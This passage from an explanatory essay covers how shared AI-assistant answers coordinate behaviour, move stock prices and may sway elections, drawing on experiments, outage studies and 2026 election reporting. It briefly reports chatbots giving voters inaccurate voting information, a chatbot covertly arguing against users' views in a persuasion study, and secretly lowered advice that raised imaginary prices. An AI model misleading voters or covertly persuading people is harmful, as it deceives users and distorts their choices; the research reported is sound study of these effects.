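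This is the best evidence that private answers can coordinate people, and it conflicts with the butcher and baker experiment. Judging by their forecasts, the students who saw the suggestion privately seem to have believed that the others had seen it too, which helps to explain the conflict. That was easy to guess in a room where everyone was using the same program, but would be harder for someone alone with a phone. The private suggestion also had an advantage over the public one, because it reappeared every round while the experimenter spoke only once. But it did almost as well as the public one in the first round after the suggestion, before any repetition.

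Advice can align people's behaviour even when it differs from person to person. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025), 129 people ran imaginary firms in groups of three. In each of 25 rounds, they chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Competitive play leads to 24.75 units per firm. If all three firms cut production to 16.5 units each, the price nearly doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third.

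Some participants received individual advice that the researchers had secretly lowered by 8.25 units, the gap between those two levels. These participants kept producing less than the competitive level and made higher profits, even though firms could receive different numbers. Participants who received honest individual advice also settled near the competitive level faster than those who all saw one shared figure. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that the individual advice may simply have been better because it responded to each firm's situation. The researchers did not test lowered advice that everyone shared, so it is unknown whether sharing it would have raised prices further.

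### The Los Angeles voter who asked Claude

A New York Times article, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Who should I vote for?* (2026), described a case of strategic advice during the 2026 primaries. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to say. Taylor then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her work out strategic options.

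She was especially torn about the mayoral race, in which the top two candidates would advance to the general election. She wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a time looked likely to be one of them. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced.

Taylor's question resembles the one facing supporters of B and C. She was willing to choose between two acceptable candidates based on which choice would hurt a third, which depended on how other people would vote. Another Californian, Robert Siebelink, narrowed a field of 61 candidates for governor to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer. He asked Claude how to vote strategically and chose Becerra.

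The rules in Los Angeles made the advice harder to get right than in the three-candidate example. Pratt would be eliminated only if two other candidates finished ahead of him. If Bass was safely first and Raman was competing with Pratt for second place, a voter who switched from Raman to Bass made it easier for Pratt to advance. If Bass was at risk instead, the advice was sound. Claude's recommendation therefore depended on a forecast of other people's votes, and a popular assistant may change those votes by giving many voters the same recommendation.

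The case does not show that Claude affected the result. It concerns one voter, and Pratt might have lost anyway. Raman advanced even though Claude had advised Taylor against voting for her. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know how many of Pratt's opponents asked an assistant, which candidate it named to each, and how they would have voted otherwise. Taylor could not tell from her chat whether other voters had received the same advice.

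### When it helps to coordinate

An answer can be valuable because many people share it. In the three-candidate election, a shared answer lets 60% of voters elect someone they prefer to A, which they can't do by voting separately for their favourites. In the Rome experiment, a short suggestion doubled the share of pairs who earned the highest possible payoff. Friends who want to use the same messaging app, or neighbours who need a meeting point after a flood, may gain more from a quick answer that everyone accepts than from a slightly better one that only some of them have seen.

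These gains may harm people outside the group. The firms that followed lowered advice made more money because their imaginary customers paid more. Rebholz and colleagues compare this with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords using data pooled from competitors. The US Department of Justice alleged that the software enabled the landlords to raise rents together. An answer that helps a majority may also determine which of its members benefit most. Supporters of B and C both gain if A loses, but whoever controls the assistant's answer also influences which of their candidates takes office.

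Shared answers are a handicap when people need to make different choices. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and 16 language models tasks with many valid answers, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When players were rewarded for matching each other, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When players were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The pattern was weaker for pairs of different models.

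The models' written reasoning often contained the right strategy, which was to pick an obscure answer. But two copies that reason in the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. Telling a model to write a long list and choose from it at random reduced these clashes. Making its word choices more random also reduced them, but the models were still worse than people at avoiding each other and became worse at matching. Telling the models that they were playing against a copy of themselves made little difference on average.

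These results matter most when assistants start to choose on their users' behalf. Agents that run on the same model could agree on a meeting place without communicating, but they would also be prone to book the same little-known restaurant. Coordination between people and models is less certain. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared more than 20 models with people, warns that it may fail if different options stand out to each group. An agent trying to find its user in Schelling's department store would have to predict where a person would go, which might be harder than predicting where another copy of the same model would go.

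## Forecasts and trading advice in financial markets

In a stock market, readers can act on a forecast within seconds, and their trades change the price it describes. If many people buy a share because they hear it will rise, they push up the price, and the forecast seems right. But if many people learn that certain shares tend to climb for days after good news, they buy as soon as the news appears, and the slow climb disappears.

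### One stock tip, read by one desk or by a million people

Suppose shares in a small company trade at $10. The company has just won a contract that makes its shares worth $10.50, but few investors have noticed. Without a tip, the price would not reach $10.50 until Friday. An assistant tells anyone who asks that the shares will rise 5%.

Buying an asset pushes up its price, an effect traders call price impact. Suppose every $1 million of purchases raises the price by 10 cents. The table compares one trading desk that spends $200,000 with a million small investors who spend $5 or $20 each.

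| Who acts on the tip | Total spent | Price after the buying | Average return once the price settles at $10.50 | Return for the last buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One desk | $200,000 | $10.02 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| A million people, $5 each | $5 million | $10.50 | 2.5% | 0% |
| A million people, $20 each | $20 million | $12.00 | −4.3% | −12.5% |

If the small investors each put in $5, they push the price to $10.50 in an afternoon. The forecast of a 5% rise comes true several days early, but hardly any of the people who followed it earn 5%. If the investors each put in $20, they spend three-quarters of the money at prices above $10.50 and lose an average of 86 cents each.

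The same buying therefore makes a forecast of the price self-fulfilling and a forecast of the reader's profit self-defeating. The reaction slope is positive for the price, because a more optimistic forecast attracts more buyers, and negative for the profit, because each buyer raises the price the next buyer pays.

A worthless tip could look just as good at first. Suppose there is no contract and the shares are worth $10. If one trading desk bought alone, the price would stay near $10 and the desk would start to doubt the assistant. If a million people each spent $5, their buying would push the price to $10.50 that afternoon, as the assistant had forecast. Anyone who checked the forecast at the close of trading would count it as a success, but the buyers would lose about 2.4% on average when the price fell back.

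Real markets dampen these effects. Professionals who think the shares are worth $10.50 will sell at $12, and $20 million would hardly move the price of a very large company. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, an economist who studies trading with language models, told the Investment Innovation Institute that such strategies suit small investors better than institutions, because a small investor's price impact is basically zero. But when a million people each invest $20 on the same tip in the same hour, their combined purchases can move the price.

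### How a known pattern disappears

The best evidence that publication defeats a forecast comes from academic journals, which have published hundreds of patterns that once predicted stock returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of them. Compared with the period that the original researchers had studied, returns were 26% lower outside that period and 58% lower after publication.

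A researcher who tests enough variables will find one that predicted past returns only by luck, and the pattern's returns will shrink even if nobody reads the paper. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% drop as the most that such luck could explain, and attributed the other 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns stayed higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where exploiting a pattern costs more.

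In larger companies, published patterns in share returns now offer little profit for further trading to remove. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 such patterns and measured the return from buying the shares each pattern favours and betting against the ones it disfavours. Up to 2005, the median return was 0.48% a month across all companies. From 2006, it was 0.07% in the larger companies that most fund managers can trade, and even small trading costs would wipe that out.

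The few patterns that still looked profitable probably did so by luck. The variance of the patterns' results was only 9% greater than chance would produce if none worked. After correcting for luck, Chen and Welch cut their estimate of the best remaining pattern's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

They don't attribute the whole decline to publication. Around the same time, American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions, and computers took over much of the trading, so it became cheaper to exploit any pattern, published or not. The decline also helps people who never read the paper, because prices reflect the available information sooner when investors trade on a pattern until it disappears.

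### Whether profits from AI news-reading are shrinking

A language model's predictions from company news could become less profitable, as published patterns do, because anybody can ask it the same question. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. They simulated buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news.

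For news released overnight, most of the gain came before ordinary investors could trade. Between the previous close and the next morning's opening, prices rose by an average of 1.27% after news that GPT-4 rated good and fell by an average of 1.79% after news it rated bad. Buying the first group and betting against the second before those moves would have earned 3.06% a day. The simulated strategy, which held its positions from the opening to the close, earned 0.34% a day before trading costs.

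That smaller gain declined over time. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which divides its average return by how much the return fluctuates, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that people who act on the same reading push the price towards it, closing the gap they hoped to profit from, but they call the evidence only suggestive. The timing also counts against this explanation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the largest part of the fall came before most investors could have used it.

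Other studies have found similar declines. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), summarizing work by Didisheim and colleagues, reports that the Sharpe ratio of another news-reading strategy drifted down from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when tools for turning text into numbers became widely available. Didisheim and colleagues blamed crowding, meaning too many investors making the same trade. *AI Governance* treats this as a sign of firms' AI systems behaving alike. In *Trading with the Devil* (2025), a strategy built on Google's forecasting model TimesFM weakened steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no sudden drop when the model became public.

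The most careful recent test found almost no opportunity left to profit from AI readings of news about large companies. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) had AI models read news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They fixed their methods in advance and held back the results for January to July 2026 until the plan was final. The readings of three commercial models had a correlation of about 0.075 with the overnight price move and about zero with the move after the market opened. A model the researchers trained themselves had a correlation of 0.065 with the whole day's move in 2025 data, but only 0.020 in the held-back period. None of their planned strategies made a reliable profit after costs.

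The models could not predict what happened after the opening, even with an unfair advantage. They all came out after the test period, so their training data might have included the outcomes, and the commercial models could often identify companies whose names the researchers had hidden.

The result from Dehkordi and colleagues is good evidence that a reader can't profit from an assistant's view of a large company's overnight news, but it doesn't show why. Prices responded to news within minutes long before language models existed, and the study did not measure how many traders were using AI. It also covered only large companies, whereas Lopez-Lira and Tang found that later price drift was strongest in small ones.

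Some investors still seem to gain. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) found that an AI agent's assessments predicted stock returns. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong describes a study in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds that did not. Funds that adopt new tools early may be better run in other ways, and they can combine a model with private data, so their success is weak evidence of what a million people could earn from the same public answer. In the theoretical model in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), the extra speed at which AI erodes a profitable signal is proportional to the correlation between the AI systems' signals, so even a thousand systems with unrelated signals would not erode it any faster.

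### What happened to trading when ChatGPT went down

A shared tip can move prices only if people trade on it. In a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group, cited in *Machine Spirits* (2026), 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year, and 37% of those used it for investment research or recommendations. That is about a fifth of all British adults, though the survey didn't measure how many bought what the AI suggested.

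Outages offer a way to measure the effect because they cut off every ChatGPT user at once, for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue studied eight outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that day, and among institutions than among small investors.

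*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours, to look for herding in 2,340 stocks. It compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages.

Prices also moved together less. The share of price movement explained by a single common factor fell from 17.0% to 11.4% across the market, and from 20.8% to 14.1% within industries. Overall volatility fell by about 9%. The market-wide part fell by 27.5%, and the company-specific part by 12.1%. In He's interpretation, ChatGPT makes small investors' mistakes more alike, so they add up across investors and stocks instead of cancelling out.

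When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors preceded price falls over the next few minutes, and prices tended to recover within three to five days, as would be expected if the selling followed a worthless tip. The recovery was weaker during ChatGPT outages. The effect was smaller for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more material to draw on. But there was no similar reversal after heavy buying, and several of the estimates for selling are only marginally significant.

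Two other results make the herding explanation less certain. If ChatGPT leads everyone to trade in the same direction, small investors' orders should be more one-sided when it is working. He found no significant change in the size of the imbalance between buying and selling, only that it fluctuated less. And a 5.6% fall in small investors' trading seems too small to explain a drop of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility. Since Cheng and colleagues found that institutions cut their trading more, professionals who lost the same tool may account for much of the change. He had no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or what it answered, and could not link any trade to a particular user.

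Evidence from Italy points the other way. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, Even-Tov and colleagues found, as He acknowledges, that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. This suggests that access to ChatGPT had helped people diversify. Fan Wu of CUHK Business School found that generative AI mostly reflects existing market sentiment and has no independent influence on trading.

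People might also trade alike because they have all become better informed. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research by Xiumin Martin and colleagues, who found that small investors' trades around companies' quarterly earnings calls have looked more like those of institutions since ChatGPT appeared. Cheng and colleagues used several measures of how well prices reflect information and concluded that the benefits of ChatGPT may outweigh its risks. A short outage can show that people rely on an assistant, but it is harder to tell from an outage whether they would have made better decisions without the assistant.

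### How alike chatbot portfolios are

Whether investors buy the same things depends on what they ask for. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings and goals, and asked four GPT models to build a portfolio for each one from the same 20 products. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between two clients' portfolios was 0.26 to 0.38, depending on the model. A score of 0.33 means that half of each client's money is in the same products in the same amounts.

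Web search made portfolios more alike for three of the four models, apparently because the search results steered them towards the same current products. The advice depended largely on clients' stated risk tolerance, which accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictable variation across most of the models, while income hardly mattered. Two people with very different finances may therefore get much the same portfolio if they both call themselves adventurous.

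Requests for individual shares lead to more concentrated advice. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected stock recommendations from several chatbots every day. The portfolios favoured large companies whose prices had been rising, but earned no statistically significant abnormal return. Media attention to a company was the main influence on whether it was chosen. One version of ChatGPT held about 20 investments and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia throughout, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026).

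A chatbot that tends to recommend shares in the news could create a feedback loop. If a share rises because people followed the chatbot's recommendation, journalists may write about the rise, and their coverage makes the chatbot more likely to recommend the share again. Carlin and colleagues measured only the link from coverage to recommendations, so the rest of the loop is conjecture. It would also take an enormous amount of money to move Nvidia's share price, though much less to move that of a small company in the news.

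Chatbots can recommend different lists of stocks and still concentrate investment in a few companies. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested models that are now out of date and found that the highest overlap between any two models' stock picks was only 0.39. Yet if everyone followed one of those models, 31.57% of the money would go into Apple.

General financial advice carries less of this risk. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's advice would move people towards diversified share funds, with less in shares as they grow older, which is close to what economic theory recommends. The advice varied with the user's gender, financial knowledge and experience of AI. Men and women were advised to hold different amounts in shares, and about two-thirds of that gap arose because they wrote different questions. If a million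 people buy a fund that holds the whole market, they spread their money over thousands of companies and barely change the price of one relative to another. They could still push the whole market up or down together.

### Language models in a herding game

Investors can also herd by copying one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models do this, using a game that other researchers had run with financial professionals. Both authors worked at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper gives their own views.

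In the game, an asset is worth 50 unless an event has changed its value to 0 or 100. If an event has occurred, nearly every trader receives a private signal that is correct 70% of the time. Each also sees the current price and what earlier traders did, then decides to buy, sell or do nothing. Traders are herding when they buy or sell in the direction most others have gone, regardless of their private signal.

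Hansen and Lee ran four sessions of eight rounds with 32 simulated traders and averaged the responses of four models, two of them versions of Claude. The models followed their private signals in 97% of decisions and never herded, while the professionals followed theirs in 51%. The professionals ignored their signals and traded anyway 12% of the time, sometimes with the crowd and sometimes against it.

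The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude calculated that the asset was worth 70 given a good signal and 30 given a bad one, so it would have sold on a bad signal. But it had ignored the information in the earlier trades. With that included, the asset was worth 96 given a good signal and 83 given a bad one, so buying was right either way. The price in this game responds too slowly to earlier trades because the market maker who sets it thinks those trades probably contain no information.

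When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions and relied fully on their own signals in only 19%. The same models can therefore act independently or herd heavily depending on a few lines of instruction, which the firm that builds a trading tool would write. The models also traded in the wrong direction a quarter of the time when red stood for good news and green for bad.

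The economist Haoyang Liu, discussing the paper at a conference (Liu, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*), asked what a private signal would be for a real AI system, since almost all of its information is public. The experiment's main weakness as a guide to chatbots is that it gives each trader separate evidence and tests whether they ignore it. A million people who ask an assistant about the same announcement start with the same evidence and, to a large extent, the same errors, so they can all buy at once without copying anyone.

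Studies of AI traders in simulated markets have produced conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices close to the asset's true value and avoided the bubbles that people create in the same experiment, but their final wealth varied less than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders behaved much more like humans. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found harmful correlations between AI traders, but it also relied entirely on simulations, and the rules and competitors in real markets could make the problem better or worse.

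### What regulators have warned about

Financial regulators began warning about correlated AI trading before they had much evidence of it. In May 2024 the European Central Bank said that widespread use of similar models could make investors interpret information more uniformly and lead to herding or bubbles (quoted in GABV's *Irrational Intelligence*). Hansen and Lee note that when the International Monetary Fund consulted people in the industry that year, herding was among the risks they named most often. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned about many firms relying on the same few models.

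In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" and so amplify volatility (Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025)). His speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025), was subtitled "Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future". *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists 2025 reports from the Bank of England and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among those identifying concentration and correlation as threats to stability.

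These are warnings about what could happen. The usual example of an actual event is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules reacted to one another and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. It happened twelve years before ChatGPT and involved automatic orders, not people reading advice. The study by He provides some of the first measurements of herding through a public chatbot, but it measured a change in everyday volatility, not a crash.

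### The essay that moved the market in February 2026

One widely read forecast moved prices in 2026, or at least helped to. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah. The essay described a scenario in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses, and the S&P 500 falls to 3,500 by 2028 (Turakhiya (2026), in *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*). Its named authors were people, and it was not a chatbot's answer.

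On Monday the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason for the fall, but noted that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Readers could evidently react to a scenario as they would to a forecast, despite the disclaimer.

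Other factors besides the essay contributed to that day's fall. Much of the financial press blamed President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, which TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* accepted as a contributing cause. Fears about AI had also been driving down stocks in one industry after another for weeks. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious than DePorre, suggesting that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Nobody can observe how the market would have moved that Monday without the essay, but comparing the industries it described as losers with similar ones it left out would give a rough estimate of its effect.

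A one-day fall also doesn't make the scenario true. Investors who sold on Monday made shares cheaper, as in the essay's scenario, but they didn't put any office workers out of a job. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the essay rested on a misunderstanding of basic economics (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

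The essay was unusually public. It circulated on Wall Street throughout Monday, so even investors who doubted it had reason to sell before others did. The same argument delivered in a million private chats might cause less of a rush, because each reader would be less sure that anyone else had seen it. But it would also be harder to answer, because only the company that runs a chatbot can see the chatbot's answers to users about a falling market, whereas Citadel could read the essay and publish a reply.

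## Forecasts and voting advice in elections

A voter acts only once, usually without seeing what other voters are doing, whereas a trader who regrets acting on a forecast can reverse the trade the next day. Herbert Simon had elections in mind when he proved that a correct public forecast can exist, but his proof can't be used to predict which way voters will move.

Some voters may switch to the candidate who is forecast to win. *The Bandwagon Effect*, a thesis on how popularity affects voting, defines this effect as voting for candidates or parties because they are popular. These voters widen the lead and make the forecast more likely to come true. Others may vote for the trailing candidate out of sympathy. This underdog effect narrows the lead and can make the forecast false. Tactical voters, who abandon a preferred candidate who has no chance in order to keep another out, can push the result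 either way.

Voters may also stay at home because the result seems settled. The forecast becomes less accurate if the leader's supporters grow complacent, and more accurate if the other side gives up. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, turnout falls but the result stays the same.

Donors, parties and journalists also read forecasts. Krause and Gahn, in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, cite research showing that parties adjust their campaigns to movements in the polls, and that polls affect how the media cover parties. Their responses to a forecast can help it come true, as when a donor gives up on a losing candidate, or help prevent the predicted result, as when a party rushes volunteers to a seat it might lose. A few dozen people who control money or airtime could matter more than thousands of ordinary readers.

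### Staying at home when the result seems settled

The best evidence on turnout comes from French territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia. Until 2005, many people there voted in presidential elections after television had announced the mainland's result. The territories had only about 1.5% of the electorate, so the mainland's result almost always decided the election. A reform then moved their voting to Saturday, the day before the mainland voted.

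Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in these territories, but only from 55% to 64% in France's eastern territories, which had always voted before the mainland result came out. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates from this comparison that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Other versions of the calculation give between 6 and 18 points. The paper found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where mainland votes do not decide who represents each territory.

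The effect was smaller in 2017, when Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before French polling stations had closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after publication.

A forecast published weeks before an election is much less certain than an exit poll, but it can seem more certain than it is. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, giving either the expected share of the vote, the chance of winning, or both. An expected 55% of the vote was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. People who read "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who read "87%" expected 64.6%, a landslide. About one in twelve of those who saw only the chance of winning seemed to mistake it for the vote share.

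Even someone who understands both a predicted vote share and a chance of winning may react to them differently. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a standard error of 2 points. Newspapers used to call that a statistical dead heat, but it means the candidate has an 84% chance of winning.

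Westwood and colleagues then tested behaviour with a game in which voting cost money. They assigned 1,171 people to teams and gave each person $15. In each of five rounds, players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast that the researchers had secretly set at random. Each 10 points that the winning chance moved away from 50% reduced voting by about 1.7 percentage points. At a chance of 90%, voting was 6.9 points lower than at even odds. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

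If the same trend held until the result was certain, voting would fall by 8.5 points, which is not far from the French estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, since paying a $1 fee is not much like waiting in a long queue on a rainy evening. But both studies suggest that some people stop voting when they think the result is settled.

### Who has to read the forecast to change the winner

A fall in turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players reacted differently depending on whether their team was ahead or behind.

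Suppose 520,000 people favour candidate A and 480,000 favour B, and 60% of each group would vote if there were no forecast. A website gives A an 84% chance of winning. If readers react as the players did, each becomes 5.8 percentage points less likely to vote.

| Who reads the forecast | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 312,000 | 288,000 | 52.0% |
| Everyone | 281,840 | 260,160 | 52.0% |
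| Half of A's supporters and a quarter of B's | 296,920 | 281,040 | 51.4% |
| All of A's supporters and none of B's | 281,840 | 288,000 | 49.5% |

The forecast changes turnout most when everyone reads it, but A's share of the vote then stays the same. The forecast makes A lose only when A's supporters read it and B's don't. A forecast from an assistant that both sides use might therefore affect the result less than one on a partisan website with a smaller audience.

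Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016. The sites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences and gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She then lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8. Almost any factor could have decided states that close, and nobody has counted the Clinton supporters who stayed home because of a forecast.

Other researchers doubt that forecasts keep people from voting. Gelman compared the Westwood paper with work by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who also found that a lead looks larger when it is given as a chance of winning than as a vote share. But when Urminsky and Shen combined four studies with 854 participants, they found no significant effect on people's intention to vote. Westwood's team replied that stated intentions are a poor guide to turnout, since 93% of the people in their own survey said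 they would vote. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle the question and did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Urminsky also pointed out that the two conditions for a large effect rarely occur together. A few abstentions could change the winner of a very close race, but a forecast near 50% misleads hardly anyone. In a lopsided race, readers badly overestimate the lead, but an enormous number of them would have to stay home to overturn it. By this argument, the risk is greatest between these extremes, in races like the one in the table, where a lead of a few points can look safe.

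### Whether voters join the winner

The French reform offers weaker evidence about bandwagons. Before it, candidates with larger leads on the mainland tended to do better in the western territories. Afterwards the relationship reversed, which Morton and colleagues interpret as the end of a bandwagon effect. But the later pattern rests on only four rounds of voting, two in 2007 and two in 2012. The figures would look much the same if the territories preferred the left, because Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, led nationally by more in 2007 than François Hollande, on the left, did in 2012.

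Brazil's presidential election of 2018 seems to provide stronger evidence. New fingerprint readers failed at some polling stations, and people were still queueing when officials began to publish the count. Voting machines that stayed open past that moment recorded more support for the leader, Jair Bolsonaro, even after adjusting for the age and education of local voters. The difference was 5.7 percentage points in the first round and 11.8 in the second. Blank and spoiled votes hardly changed. Voters had no tactical reason to switch in the second round, when only two candidates were left, so it looks as though some switched from Fernando Haddad to the likely winner.

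An effect in that direction is plausible, but the estimated size is hard to believe. The estimate implies that Haddad's second-round vote on the late machines was about 28% lower than it would otherwise have been. If late voters were otherwise typical, an effect that large would require at least 28% of each machine's users to have voted after the count appeared, even if every Haddad supporter among them switched. The records include the time of each machine's last vote, but not how many people voted after the count appeared. Other differences between places with long and short delays probably explain part of the gap.

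Ordinary polls seem to influence voters less than partial results do. In *The problem of feedback loops*, Arnesen (2018) concluded from a study with three colleagues that fears about exposing citizens to opinion polls may be unwarranted. In a much older experiment, Fleitas likewise found that bare poll numbers did not make people switch their votes.

The way poll numbers are presented can also affect votes. In a German survey experiment, Krause and Gahn showed everyone the same polls but gave only some the margins of error. When the race was close, those who saw the margins were more likely to choose one of the two largest parties, apparently because the contest looked more open. An assistant that leaves out the margin of error to keep its answer short could change some votes without changing the forecast.

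The evidence is better for a bandwagon effect than for an underdog effect, but no study gives a figure that holds for elections in general. The two reactions can partly cancel each other out, as in the festival example.

### How voters used assistants in 2026

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, two in five Americans had used AI to research candidates or ballot questions, according to a National Conference on Citizenship survey summarised in UA.News' *Майже 40% відповідей чатботів про вибори містили помилки*. But 60% had little or no confidence that the tools would treat candidates impartially.

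Reporters interviewed some voters who used chatbots to research or compare candidates, one who used them to check news stories, and another who saw no need for them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. Lisa Veldran, a retired city council employee in Wisconsin, asked Gemini for a table comparing two candidates for governor after a third had dropped out. Tyler Black of Nashville used chatbots only for local races, not for the House or Senate. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*, a Californian said AI might be useful for "the more obscure elections", where other sources are scarce.

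These interviews are few, but they suggest that assistants may have the most influence in small races. A voter has seen dozens of polls and reports on the presidential race before asking an assistant about it, but may have seen none on the race for county commissioner, which a few hundred votes can decide.

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven popular chatbots and AI search tools with questions that voters ask, including who would win. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that in October, across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

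Answers about how to vote were worse, with 13.9% inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9% of cases, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about a third of the time, and ChatGPT's about a tenth of the time. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG said it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

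Other tests gave very different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. In tests described by CyberScoop, the error rates in 2025 were 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. Both fell to zero in 2026, when the testers repeated the exercise in three states. The testers asked different questions and probably defined errors differently, so averaging the rates would mean little.

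None of these rates measures how well assistants forecast elections. IFPG's overall figure combines questions about likely winners with questions about policies, scandals and candidates' backgrounds. A reasonable forecast can also turn out wrong, and it can't be checked when the assistant gives it, as a registration deadline can.

### Why persuasion experiments do not settle the question

AI can sway opinion when it argues. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

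Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot changed views on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. Another chatbot argued against users' views without telling them, but only when the policy came up, and changed their views by about 1 point after eight weeks.

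Neither experiment measures the effect of a neutral forecast. A persuasive chatbot argues for one side, whereas a forecast that A has an 84% chance of winning changes what readers believe about other voters without giving them a reason to like A. That may lead some readers to vote for A, others to vote for B, and others to stay home. A researcher who asked readers only what they thought of A could miss all of these effects.

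The effect of a forecast, more than that of an argument, can depend on who else has read it, because a tactical voter gains little from switching candidates unless others do too.

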